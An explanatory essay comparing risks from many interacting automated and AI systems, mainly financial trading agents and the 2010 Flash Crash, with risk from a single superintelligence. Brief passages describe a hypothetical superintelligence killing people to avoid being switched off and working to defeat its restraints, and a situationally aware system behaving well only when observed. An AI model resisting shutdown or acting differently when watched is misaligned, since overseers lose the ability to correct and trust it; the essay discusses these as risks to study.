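# Risks from many interacting AI systems compared with the risk from a single superintelligence

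## The two risks and the claim that one is neglected

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two ways it could do great harm. In the first, many AI systems of limited ability interact in markets, power grids and computer networks faster than people can follow, and their interactions cause the damage. In the second, a single system far more capable than any human pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests, and people fail to stop it. Some critics argue that the first risk is nearer, but that worry about the second, which they often picture as a machine becoming self-aware, draws attention away from it.

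A stock market gives a simple example of interaction. Suppose several firms run trading programs that each sell shares once the price falls below a certain level. A small drop triggers one program, its sales lower the price enough to trigger others, and the price may collapse before a human trader understands what is happening. None of the programs is broken or especially clever. The best-known real case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a case study.

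The usual illustration of the risk from a single superintelligence is a thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, in which people tell an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. In the version retold in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the AI might kill people so that nobody can switch it off, and might then turn their bodies into paperclips. It could do this without malice, because staying switched on and gathering material are useful for almost any goal, even a trivial one.

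In the market example, the problem comes from how the programs interact, and people can't stop it by shutting down one machine. The paperclip story involves a single machine whose goal causes the problem and which resists attempts to shut it down.

### Terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. An AI agent, which need not be as capable, is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Agents form a multi-agent system when each one's results depend on what the others do. They can fail together through miscoordination (they share a goal but their actions clash), conflict (their goals differ) or collusion (they cooperate in a way that harms others).

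*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-agent risks as hazards that tests of single agents cannot predict. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that two systems can each be sound and still be dangerous together. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. When the two models had to clear a path together in simulated scenes, they failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. The researchers built in the clash deliberately, so the figures don't indicate how often such clashes occur on real roads.

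Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a power grid, fails rather than just one part. The term comes from finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) extends it to any misbehaving system whose effects could reach a large part of society. The paper gives the example of an error in an AI-run power grid that blacks out a whole region.

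In the market example, the falling price causes sales, which lower the price further. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens it. In a cascade, each part that fails overloads or disables others, as when a power line fails and neighbouring lines have to carry its load. In a correlated failure, systems fail together because they share a model, data source, supplier or rule, even if none of them affects the others. A circuit breaker, as stock exchanges use the term, is a rule that automatically halts activity when some limit is crossed.

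An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to it. On the decisive route, one overwhelming event, such as the escape of a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock that it would once have survived.

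### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The idea that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts works properly is older than the present wave of AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984) from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property. An assembly line largely lacks it, since faults at different points on the line will not combine in surprising ways. Tight coupling means that the parts have so little slack or delay between them that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A system can have either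 property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take the class of one who falls ill and a dean can reverse a bad decision the next month.

Where both properties are present, small failures can combine, defeat the safeguards and spread. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have dealt with any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are inevitable in such a system, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since each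 one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

This theory doesn't require the parts to be intelligent, and Perrow's own list of complex and tightly coupled systems includes banking and finance. He also noticed that such systems need two kinds of control that are hard to combine. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, while complexity requires decisions by the people nearest the fault, because only they can make sense of it. This dilemma is relevant to anything that runs at machine speed.

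The theory gives the critics good reason to expect unforeseen failures among closely linked AI systems, but much weaker reason to expect enormous ones. Perrow himself says that most accidents, even in dangerous systems, are component failures, in which something broke and someone could have prevented it. He puts Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in that class. A bad failure in an automated system is therefore not necessarily an example of dangerous interaction. Perrow also thought it very hard to have a catastrophe. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. None became another Bhopal, because the wind, the crowding or some other necessary condition was missing.

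High Reliability Theory, a rival to Perrow's theory, holds that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep risky systems safe. Scott Sagan compared the two theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and found that Perrow's fit better. *Beyond Normal Accidents* finds limitations in both and proposes a systems approach instead.

### Self-awareness is not a premise

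The phrase "self-aware superintelligence" combines two ideas that the main arguments keep separate. Bostrom's definition explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his case on machines that pursue a badly specified objective worldwide with superhuman ability. This argument doesn't depend on whether the machines feel anything.

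VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues in more detail that the danger from AI grows with its intelligence and does not directly depend on whether it is conscious. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and consciousness as the capacity for experience. If someone made a present-day AI conscious without making it more capable, he argues, it would have roughly the intelligence of a mouse and pose no threat to humanity. He also cites a thought experiment of Russell's in which an analyst works out that a program will destroy the human race, and the prediction does not change when the analyst learns that running the program will also create a conscious mind.

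VanRullen allows for two indirect connections between machine consciousness and risk, both conjectural. A conscious machine might feel empathy and so be safer. But the computations that produce consciousness might also be necessary for very high intelligence, in which case consciousness would arrive together with the greater risk that such intelligence brings.

A narrower sense of "self-aware" does matter for safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "situational awareness" for a system's working knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. A system with that knowledge could behave well when observed and badly otherwise, whether or not it is conscious.

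Public debate often conflates machine consciousness with the risk from superintelligence, but proving that machines cannot be conscious would not refute the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous. VanRullen calls the leap from machine consciousness to doom a "common media trope". It also appears in academic writing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) portrays people who warn of existential risk as convinced that artificial consciousness is imminent, as some no doubt are. But when *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke the arguments of speakers on AI risk into chains of reasoning, one premise on the pessimistic side was that a superintelligence need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. Only four speakers argued this way, so the finding does not show how common the view is.

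### What "narrow" means now

Critics usually contrast superintelligence with "narrow" AI, but the meaning of "narrow" has become less clear. It used to mean that engineers had trained a model for one task and it could do nothing else. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that developers now train one large model in advance and adapt it to many uses. The two driving models in the ambulance experiment began as copies of GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

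Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues explain in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) why general models keep ending up in narrow jobs. Developers wrap a model in software that builds in knowledge of one field, often making it perform worse in others, and customers have little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialised agent is good enough. It therefore makes more sense to define a narrow AI system by its job, as one that people build or deploy for a limited task such as trading, pricing or balancing a power grid.

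On this definition, a narrow job no longer guarantees narrow abilities. A model that a firm uses to answer customers may also be able to write software, and may do so if something goes wrong. Two narrow systems also aren't necessarily independent, because they may be copies of one base model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage for agents that have to work together, but it also means that a flaw in one is probably a flaw in both.

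The distinction between one system and many is less clear than the two opening examples suggest. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a group of less capable agents that pass work to one another. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for a network of computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community because he didn't consider them intellects. A well-organised group of agents might therefore count as either one system or many.

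### Four statements in one

The neglect claim is the claim that attention to superintelligence leaves the risks from interacting systems understudied. People who make it tend to assert several things together, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. It divides into four statements:

1. Attention is skewed towards superintelligence and away from interacting systems.
2. The risk from interaction is large.
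3. Attention to one risk reduces attention to the other.
4. The next unit of research effort should move from superintelligence to interaction.

Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and Tomašev and colleagues criticize safety research for mostly assuming one monolithic system. But research on single systems is not always about superintelligence. The methods that Tomašev and colleagues list as designed for a single AI include those that companies use every day to control how ordinary chatbots behave. Governments may also lean the opposite way from researchers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI summit, and supports that shift.

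We can judge the size of the risk from interacting AI systems only by studying cases, and "large" needs a definite meaning. Frequent losses of a few billion dollars and a tiny chance of human extinction are both large risks, but in different senses, and they call for different remedies.

The claim that one concern crowds out the other is causal. Richards and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that legislators pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and money spent on one problem is not available for another. This is plausible, but the concerns they want to protect, such as surveillance, disinformation, bias and jobs, do not include accidents among interacting systems. Hammond and colleagues, who do care about interaction, explain its neglect without mentioning superintelligence. They say it was neglected because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare when they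 wrote and researchers had not yet made even single agents safe. If they are right, interaction risks could be badly neglected even if concern about superintelligence crowds nothing out.

Whether effort should move depends on what one more researcher or grant would achieve. Moving it could make sense even if neither concern has ever taken funding from the other. It could also be a mistake if nobody knows how to make progress on the risks from interaction, even if those risks are serious and neglected.

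### Six questions for every case

Seven cases bear on these statements. Five are recorded events, experiments or deployments, and two are scenarios, one of accumulating failures and one of a superintelligence that escapes control. The same six questions apply to each:

- What interacted?
- How fast did it happen?
- What linked the parts?
- What harm followed?
- What stopped it?
- Could the harm have become irreversible?

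The questions about interaction, speed and links come largely from Perrow. If only one component broke, the case is a component failure and supports no conclusion about interaction. Speed should be judged against how quickly the people in charge can respond, since a failure that takes an hour may be slow for a trading desk but too fast for a regulator. The link may be visible, such as a market price or a cable, or unnoticed, such as a base model that rival firms all use.

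How the damage was stopped matters as much as its size. A circuit breaker that worked as intended is evidence that ordinary engineering can contain the risk, but if someone happened to notice the problem in time, the next case may end differently. The question about irreversibility separates harm with no recovery, which is the concern in the argument about superintelligence, from expensive accidents that engineers repair the same day. Investigators and experimenters can supply most of the answers for the five recorded cases, while the answers for the two scenarios follow from assumptions and are only as reliable as those assumptions.

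## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of trading programs causing damage by interacting. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent nearly five months reconstructing it. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a market already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 2.5%, and buyers were becoming scarce.

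The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. That morning, standing offers to buy E-minis totaled nearly $6 billion. By 2:30 p.m., they had fallen to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while this entire sale took about 20 minutes.

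The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the E-mini fell by about 3%. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

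The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Few traders were buying contracts to hold. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the E-mini lost another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

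At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them until it reopened the market with an auction. Prices then steadied and began to rise. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so during the recovery, finishing at about 2:51. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, since the same program did far less harm once buyers had returned.

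Individual shares had a separate crisis as the E-mini recovered. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving sharply, and staff had to work out whether the cause was bad data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed cautiously or traded by hand, and a significant number withdrew. Orders to buy or sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers post far from the real price because they must always quote one. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

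Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the main indices closed about 3% down. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. This reversed the most extreme losses, but the trade still stood for someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price.

### What the high-frequency traders did

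In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. From over 15,000 accounts, they selected those that traded all day while holding only small positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They based this classification on the three earlier days so that behaviour during the crash could not affect it.

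These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. During the collapse, the second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price stayed much the same as on the previous days, while that of slower market makers changed. But their normal behaviour was unlike that of a traditional dealer, who buys when others want to sell. They tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and they were quick to take the last orders available at the old price. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all sales to standing buy orders, but 55% of those just before the price dropped.

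The programs did the same thing during the crash as they did every day, but the result on 6 May was different because few others were willing to buy. This fits Perrow's account of accidents in which the parts work as intended, but it doesn't clear the high-frequency traders of responsibility. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that such traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they draw no causal conclusion from comparing holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

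One way to test whether fast trading causes crashes is to remove it, which is possible only in a simulation. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) models a market with slow and fast traders and produces crashes of at least 5% that reverse within 30 minutes. No such crashes occur when the model contains only slow traders. This shows that adding fast traders can be enough to cause these crashes, but the result depends on the trading rules chosen for the model.

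### The dispute over causes

Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Other researchers have emphasized particular factors. One study reviewed by Kirilenko and colleagues argues that the arbitrage between E-minis and shares may have broken down, and another finds warning signs in the flow of orders hours earlier. Nanex, a market data firm, claimed that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for buyers, but later work on its trades found that about half of its orders were designed to sell immediately.

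In April 2015 US authorities identified a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader plans to cancel, so as to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's complaint, his program placed large sell orders above the market price on 6 May and kept moving them so that nobody could buy from him. At times these orders made up a fifth or more of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

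Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the market, but his plea did not establish that he caused the crash. According to the authorities' timeline, he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall, though his orders may have helped to frighten buyers away before then. Even so, a false signal from one trader could do great damage only because many other programs were reacting to the same market.

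### How a feedback loop multiplies a fall

Suppose that some event lowers a price by an amount d, and that each fall triggers further selling, which causes another fall g times as large. The second fall is gd, the third is g²d, and so on. The total fall T is

T = d + gd + g²d + g³d + …

Multiplying every term by g gives the same series without its first term, so T − gT = d. Hence, for any g between 0 and 1,

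T = d / (1 − g).

If the first fall is 1%, the total is 2% at g = 0.5 and 10% at g = 0.9. The total grows very quickly as g nears 1. It is 20% at g = 0.95, and at g = 0.99 the formula gives 100%, which would take the price to zero. At g = 1 every fall causes another of the same size, so the series has no finite sum. Real selling then continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading.

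The formula also shows why an early halt helps. With g = 0.9 and a first fall of 1%, a halt after five rounds limits the total fall to about 4.1%, compared with 10% without a halt. If the halt also brings back buyers, g is lower when trading resumes.

The fund's program ignored price, so its own feedback loop ran through volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's first sales increased trading volume, which made it sell faster. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands m times within a minute, counting the original sale. That would add m contracts to the volume, and the program would sell 0.09m more in the next minute, so here g = 0.09m. If nobody resold the contracts, m would be 1 and the loop would be weak. The loop would reach the critical point when m was about 11. Nobody has published a value of m for that afternoon, but rapid trading among high-frequency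 firms would have raised it.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated a related quantity from E-mini data for 1998 to 2010. Their model treats each price change as caused either by outside news or by an earlier price change. They found that news accounted for about 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 onwards. On those figures, one piece of news led to about 1.4 price changes in 1998 and at least 3.3 in the later years. The model counts changes of any size in either direction, so these results don't give a value for g. It also assumes that news arrives at a steady rate within each window of 10 to 30 minutes, so a burst of news could look like feedback.

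### Price jumps too fast for people

The E-mini fell slowly enough that a person might have noticed while it was happening. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, studied price jumps that end before anyone could react. Their 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, reports 18,520 such events in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They argue that only machines interact in the market at timescales below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. They propose that these jumps come from crowding, in which many programs use the same strategy and trade in the same direction together because few strategies can run at such speed. Financial agents built on one language model might also crowd, but because they share a model.

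Many of these jumps have a simpler explanation. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked at 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of 2014 and 2021. They counted a jump when the price moved by more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades and in under 1.5 seconds. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 jumps were in one airline's shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back.

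In many cases, a single change in the best available price was nearly large enough to meet the definition by itself. The largest of these changes tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the difference between buying and selling prices had usually widened before the jump. Henrichs and his co-authors infer that traders had cancelled standing orders and left gaps between the remaining ones, so that an ordinary order moved the price a long way. Humans can cancel orders and trade into such gaps as easily as programs can.

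This weakens the case that interacting machines caused the jumps, since thousands of brief price jumps may have happened because the market had few standing orders at those moments. Henrichs and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms, and they had no access to the full list of standing orders, which could settle the question. Whatever the cause, nobody can intervene during a jump that lasts less than a second. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) notes that these events usually affect one stock at a time, which makes them a poor guide to how often a whole market might fail.

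### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In a 2013 order against the firm, the SEC traced the loss to an incomplete software update. A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant to switch on the new code instead started a disused function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that they had been filled. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders.

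Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then developed the same fault. The loss nearly destroyed Knight, which survived the following week only because other firms rescued it with $400 million.

Knight's losses were larger and more lasting than those of many traders in the Flash Crash, but the case is weak evidence about interaction between systems. In Perrow's terms it was mainly a component failure, because one firm's system was broken and better testing or a limit on its total orders would have contained the problem. On 6 May, repairing a single program would not have removed the danger, because the fund's program followed its instructions and the high-frequency traders' programs behaved as usual.

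### Circuit breakers and whether they work

The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger on 6 May because the indices did not fall far enough. Later that month, the SEC's chair testified that the agency was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. From June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 stock paused for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, and in September the SEC extended the rule to more shares and some funds.

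A system called "limit up-limit down" began to replace these pauses in 2013. It blocks trades outside a moving band around the recent average price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also tightened the market-wide rule. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

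The five-second halt in the E-mini is the most striking evidence that such rules can work, because the price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. But it is a single case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halt. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% rule halted US stock trading on four days. An industry working group later judged that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, though its members included the exchanges that operate the rule.

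Evidence from 24 August 2015 is less favourable. The band system caused nearly 1,300 pauses that day, many of them in exchange-traded funds. These funds' prices depend on the shares they hold, so halts in some securities made it harder to price others. The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling, because traders try to get out before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect, and in the formula above it raises g as the price approaches the limit.

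This effect may have occurred in China in January 2016, when regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, each time reaching the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Chinese shares were already under pressure, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the falls, but the limits were close enough together to give traders good reason to sell quickly.

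The Flash Crash shows that uncoordinated pauses can make a crash worse. The E-mini halt stopped everyone in that market at once and gave buyers time to return. Trading firms' individual pauses, however, took buyers out of the stock market while sell orders kept arriving. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they helped produce the one-cent trades.

### Bostrom's reading of the crash

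Nick Bostrom described the crash early in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the danger from a single superintelligence to a wide audience. He concluded from it that simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects, and that the risk may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Critics of the focus on a single superintelligence share this concern.

Bostrom also used the crash to illustrate a danger within a single program. The fund's instruction relied on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of willing buyers. That is usually reasonable, but the program kept following the instruction after the assumption had failed. He feared that a superintelligence would likewise keep pursuing a badly chosen goal, with far more power to carry it out.

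Finally, Bostrom pointed out that automation had helped to end the crash as well as cause it. The exchange had set up an automatic halt in advance because people could not have reacted in time, and he thought advanced AI would need automatic protections for the same reason. The comparison is limited because the trading programs could not override the halt and had no goal that would lead them to try, whereas Bostrom's main worry was a system that would work to defeat whatever restrained it.

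## Financial AI agents that share the same models

The trading programs involved in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 belonged to many firms, followed different rules and affected one another through prices. AI agents built on the same language model can act in the same way even without affecting one another. Suppose a thousand savers each have an agent that decides whether to sell after bad news. If the agents all run on one model, they will tend to interpret the news the same way and sell at the same time, even though none has information about the others.

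### Why adding agents does not cancel out shared errors

Suppose that N agents each decide how much of a share to buy or sell. Let σ² be the variance of each decision, which measures how widely it varies around its average, and let ρ be the correlation between any two decisions. It is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the total is σ² for each of the N agents plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average decision:

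Var(average) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If 1,000 agents place uncorrelated orders (ρ = 0), the variance of their average order is 0.001σ², because most of the purchases and sales cancel out. With ρ = 0.3, it is σ²(0.3 + 0.7/1,000) = 0.3007σ², about 300 times as large. If σ is $100, the standard deviation of the agents' combined net order is about $3,200 with ρ = 0 and about $55,000 with ρ = 0.3.

Adding agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the variance never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.3, the average decision of a million agents has a variance of 0.3000007σ², about the same as that of 3.3 independent agents (1/ρ).

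Correlation among agents is harmful when their shared interpretation is wrong, or when so many orders arrive at once that the price overshoots. Without either problem, correlated selling can move the price to where it should be, as when every agent sells because a company really is failing.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

In the preprint *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage household wealth. Each agent assesses the shares of 20 large US companies, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades.

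These agents follow simple rules and are not language models, but their views agree about as much as measurements of real models suggest. Each view has a part common to all models, a part specific to one provider, and a part that reflects the client's own circumstances. Kohli assumes that this last part makes up 40% of the variance. He takes the overlap between different providers' models from an estimate by Ross and colleagues, and the providers' shares from figures on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use.

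These numbers imply an average correlation of about 0.49. By the formula above, the agents' views vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Splitting the clients among very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the models have so much in common.

Prices in the simulation follow resampled daily returns from 1990 to 2022, plus the effect of the agents' own orders. Half the agents cut their holdings when measured volatility rises above a target, and 30% sell half of theirs once a client's portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves.

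Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed the whole market down over five-day periods, and reported the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Another set of runs with the baseline settings gave 1.95% for the 5% share, so these figures are rough. The AI agents' falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser with identical views that reviewed clients monthly on staggered dates, though at the 5% share the margin of error nearly includes no difference. Everyday volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would miss the danger.

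### Shared models and shared selling rules

These falls stayed about the same or became slightly smaller when clients moved from fully independent views to a single provider. This is because a view usually favours some shares over others, so an agent that acts on it sells one share to buy another. Kohli concludes that similar models make clients crowd into or out of the same shares, while market-wide selling comes from risk rules that make agents cut all their holdings at once.

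The evidence for the part of this conclusion about crowding is weaker. On Kohli's measure, price distortions in individual shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85% when agents acted more strongly on their views. But dividing the clients equally among ten providers reduced crowding by only 1% (±3), or by 5% (±3) when agents acted strongly on their views. Making the views more personal reduced it by 10% to 15%.

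The finding about market-wide selling also depends on a design choice. The model keeps the risk rules separate from the agents' views, so a shared view rarely leads everyone to sell everything. A real language model might make both decisions, and another of the experiments suggests what could happen then. When Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic about the market as a whole for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

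In the simplest version of the theory, selling rules multiply an initial fall by 1/(1 − g), as in the feedback loop behind the Flash Crash, and the fall grows without limit once agents control a large enough share of the market. The main simulation has no such threshold because each additional order moves the price less than the one before. This result holds only if other investors keep buying. Kohli represented buyers withdrawing by letting the price effect of orders grow up to threefold in volatile markets, and agents' selling then pushed prices down without limit in one of three simulated economies.

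Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents added about 8.6 percentage points to the 2020 crash, which was a 39.7% fall without them, and deepened the 1998 and 2011 falls by 2.5 and 1.8 points. They reduced the 2008 fall by 1.5 points because they sold early and began buying back before the market reached bottom. The effect in 2022 was too small to distinguish from zero. These results suggest that the danger lies mainly in fast crashes, though "fast" here still means days or weeks. The simulation advances one day at a time, so it tests whether agents act alike but not whether they act too quickly for people to respond.

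### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy with agents managing 5% of the market. The margins are 95% intervals, and the last column shows clients' risk-adjusted returns.

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide falls | Change in clients' yearly return, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Personal share of each view raised from 40% to 80% | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
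| Strong random noise added to views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Cap on agents' daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spread trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

The effective remedies all stop agents from selling at the same moment. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, because all agents see the same volatility figure and would otherwise react to it together. Slower selling worked best for rules that respond to losses. With all three measures in place, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days. In the replay of 2020, the measures reduced the extra fall from 8.6 to 2.5 points, but with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

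A regulator could watch for this danger without seeing any client's account. Kohli built a warning measure from the agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far orders move prices. In simulated economies not used to fit it, the measure explained a little over half the variation in later worst-case falls, while the providers' market shares explained none.

These results all come from one model, which has 20 equally sized companies and no professional traders who might profit by buying when the agents sell. Such traders could make the market more stable, or less stable if they sold ahead of the agents.

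### Warnings from central banks

In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond alike to the same triggers. She said the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives had drifted from the original ones. She asked, as a question for research and not yet a proposal, whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

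A trading halt might help less when agents share a model than the five-second pause in E-mini futures trading did in 2010, because the agents would still share the model when trading resumed. People would have to use the halt to correct the model or take over from it, which takes longer than five seconds.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned in Milan on 16 November 2026 that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour and disrupt markets, CNA reported. He had raised the concern by February 2025, when Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) quoted him on herding and the concentration of risk.

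Supervision still concentrates on individual banks. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) says that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators amended their guidance on banks' models in April so that it doesn't apply to generative or agentic AI, though she expects other risk-management practices to cover these systems. By October the same three regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could answer these questions well and still use the same model as its rivals. Breeden similarly said that regulators must ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do.

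### Bank runs within minutes

Barr also discussed bank deposits in his Milan speech. A bank lends out much of the money its customers deposit, so it can fail if too many of them want it back at once. Customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, but an AI agent could watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move the money immediately. Barr warned that if many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators could step in. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) describes this part of the speech in detail.

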